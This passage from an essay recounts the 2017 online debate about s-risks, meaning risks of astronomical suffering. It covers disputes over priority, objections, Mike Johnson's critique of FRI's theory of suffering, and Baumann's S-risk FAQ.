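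Sotala remembered things differently. He wrote that the usual view on LessWrong was that if AI went wrong, everyone would probably die, and that the next most likely outcome was a future that violated human values even if it made people very happy. He had seen arguments about one notorious scenario in which a future AI system punished people, but nobody had concluded that such outcomes deserved separate work. Dai pointed to discussions from 2012 and reminded cousin_it of taking part in them. cousin_it replied that the new element was realising that the suffering an AI system caused could far exceed the good a successful one would do.

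komponisto then argued that decision theory, which many people on the site studied, already covered such risks. Another user replied that decision theory ranks outcomes without caring what they are. The worst option in a problem might be death or extreme torture, and the mathematics would be the same. komponisto eventually conceded that it might not have been conventional wisdom to look for separate strategies against the worst outcomes. Sotala said he had taken that to be one of the main contributions of Daniel's piece, so the two largely agreed by the end. Similarly, a commenter on the EA Forum recalled that members of the Extropians, an early futurist discussion group, had worried about undesirable futures as well as extinction in the late 1990s. But the group had been mostly optimistic, and had concentrated more on value drift than on suffering.

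Even if the idea was old, many readers noticed it in June 2017. A user called casebash thought many of them hadn't known how bad s-risks could be, and credited Daniel with a convincing argument. Earlier articles had discussed the energy efficiency of pleasure or used forbidding terms such as "computronium", a hypothetical material that is as good as possible at computing. casebash also thought the title helped, because "s-risks" was catchy to anyone who knew "x-risks", and the 2016 paper hadn't used the term in its title.

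This is one reader's account, but it is plausible and fits what cousin_it told Althaus about reading similar articles without being shaken. The talk also had a video, a story from television and the word "worst" in its title, so the name may explain only part of its effect. Readers also found the name easy to copy, and one proposed "a-risks", in which humanity destroys alien civilisations, and "l-risks", which would kill all life on Earth.

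### Objections to the argument

A reader who admitted to little experience of philosophy listed eight reactions to the notes. One was that Daniel seemed to define s-risks as the worst possible things and then conclude that altruists should work on them, which the reader called "a little vacuous". The reader suspected this criticism was unfair, and it was, since Daniel had set out that argument in order to reject it. But a title about the worst existential risks encourages the misreading, especially since few people read long online posts closely.

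The same reader thought that causing an s-risk would be difficult, because a system designed to make people suffer would have to understand human values almost as well as a good one. Another user answered that this applies only to *maximising* suffering. Filling space with people in bad conditions and stopping them from escaping would be enough to create an astronomical amount, and the user gave "immortal Pol Pot with space travel" as an example. The first reader accepted the correction. The distinction also explains why Christiano and Daniel could reach different conclusions. Ordinary cruelty on a cosmic scale would meet Daniel's definition, while Christiano was mostly interested in the much rarer and much worse case of maximised suffering.

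Some readers were not persuaded by the approach. One called it a recipe for Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. cousin_it replied that this would be true only if events with a one-in-a-million chance were as rare as meeting God in person. Another critic argued that conflict, the most convincing of Daniel's routes, becomes less likely with superintelligence, since one system would probably take control quickly. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still haven't formed a single power. The critic still thought a cosmic conflict was unlikely.

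The notes also described s-risks as "roughly as severe as factory farming, but with an even larger scope". A reader who considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food responded to the first half with "/facepalm". Tomasik explained that "severe" meant only how badly each individual fares. Another user thought the line assumed a vegan audience and would sound to anyone else like a list that ran from murder to jaywalking. Gloor answered that more than half the population probably disapproves of factory farming. The critic replied that most of them knew nothing about farming and were only signalling. Neither had any data, but the exchange showed that a comparison that had worked at a conference with mostly vegan food could put off other readers.

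### Could the institute define suffering?

In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, published a long critique of FRI on the EA Forum. He described Daniel as FRI's executive director and praised FRI for taking suffering seriously and not being afraid to seem weird. But he argued that the theory of mind it had adopted made its goal impossible to define.

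The theory was analytic functionalism, which holds that consciousness is nothing more than what a brain does, such as processing information and producing behaviour. Johnson took his account of it mostly from Tomasik, who thought the boundaries of consciousness were partly up to us. Tomasik compared asking whether a program is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table.

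Johnson replied with an invented word, "gnireffus", which is "suffering" spelled backwards. He argued that listeners would doubt anyone who called gnireffus the worst thing in the universe and preventing "g-risks" a moral duty, but who also said that nobody could objectively say what gnireffus was. He also argued that people who accept such a theory of suffering have no way to settle disagreements. Tomasik believed that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky, who held similar views about the mind, was confident that they don't. If the theory can't settle whether dogs suffer, Johnson argued, it is unlikely to settle whether artificial minds do.

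Johnson also made a more technical objection. With an elaborate enough interpretation, one could describe the motion of the molecules in a shaken bag of popcorn as a computation that simulates a person being tortured. If suffering is a matter of computation, and nothing in the physics determines which computation is taking place, then no fact determines whether shaking the bag hurts anyone. Johnson thought this problem was fatal to FRI's mission.

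A commenter pointed to a possible answer from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the popcorn doesn't help anyone work out the result faster, it isn't contributing to the computation, and the person who devised the interpretation has done all the computing. This rules out the silliest cases but may not settle the hard ones. Another commenter doubted that the problem was unique to functionalism, since rival theories such as dualism don't specify which beings are conscious either.

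Daniel answered the charge of vagueness before publication, in a private message that Johnson quoted. He asked why fuzzy edges should be a problem for the concept of suffering when nobody minds them in the concept of a table. Johnson replied that a word with no objective definition gets its meaning from ordinary use and loses it in unfamiliar settings, and FRI wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and video game characters. This is a good reply, because nobody's welfare depends on whether a rock is a table. It also matters for s-risks, because two people who agree on every physical fact about a future full of worker programs could disagree on whether it contains any suffering.

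Finally, Johnson raised a practical worry. He thought it was dangerous to combine the beliefs that suffering is the thing that is bad, that eliminating it is critically important, and that each person must define it for themselves, because together they could justify anything. He added that FRI had always been thoughtful and cooperative.

Sotala, who worked for the institute, replied that he hadn't been persuaded of the view Johnson was attacking, and that none of the three papers he was writing with help from colleagues assumed it. Another member wrote that before 2016 the group had considered suffering-focused values nearly essential in a researcher, but had since relaxed this requirement. Some part-time staff and interns had believed that there were objective facts about experience. These replies show that Johnson had mistaken Tomasik's philosophy for the institute's. They don't explain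 how anybody could recognise suffering in an artificial mind, a question every member had to answer to study s-risks, whatever their theory.

Johnson's group proposed that how pleasant an experience is depends on the symmetry of a mathematical object that represents it. One commenter doubted the mathematics, because the same thing can be symmetric in one representation and not in another. Johnson wrote that nobody yet knew whether the predictions were right.

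### Baumann's answers

*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017), published on 13 September 2017 and also posted on the EA Forum, answered common misunderstandings. Baumann was in close contact with FRI but wasn't on its staff. The Boston audience had asked for an example that didn't involve AI, and he gave the example of humans spreading wild animals to other planets. He also answered a worry that Daniel's title may have encouraged, writing that people can work on s-risks and still think a utopia is quite possible, as long as they believe the chance of a very bad outcome isn't negligible.

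Baumann gave the familiar example of factory farming to optimists who expected technology to reduce suffering. He added that the share of suffering could fall while the total rose. If the population grew a million times larger and each person suffered a thousandth as much, total suffering would be a thousand times greater.

Some readers thought future generations would know better how to prevent s-risks, so there was no hurry. Baumann gave four reasons to start early: society might commit to a bad course before anyone noticed, later researchers would need earlier work to build on, future people might not care enough, and smarter-than-human AI might arrive this century. The third reason supports building a movement more than research, and the first is persuasive only if people today can tell which commitments are dangerous.

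He cited three theories of consciousness that he said allow for artificial sentience in principle. But proponents of one of them, integrated information theory, hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a brain. If they are right, many of the scenarios with vast numbers of suffering programs would contain no suffering.

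Under the FAQ, an EA Forum reader asked why anyone should count total suffering, which grows with the population, instead of suffering per person. Another reader answered that using the average leads to absurd results. If a billion people are in torment, adding a billion more in slightly milder torment lowers the average, but nobody would call that an improvement.

That second reader also criticised the view that only suffering counts. Suppose a population lives in lifelong bliss, except that each person once feels a pinprick. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture of seven billion people, so the view ranks the blissful world below the tortured one. The reader called this crazy. People who put suffering first can avoid this conclusion by denying that small pains add up to torture, as some of them do. The objection applied more strongly to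 Baumann's FAQ, because it kept the 2016 definition of an s-risk, under which the blissful world counts as an s-risk.
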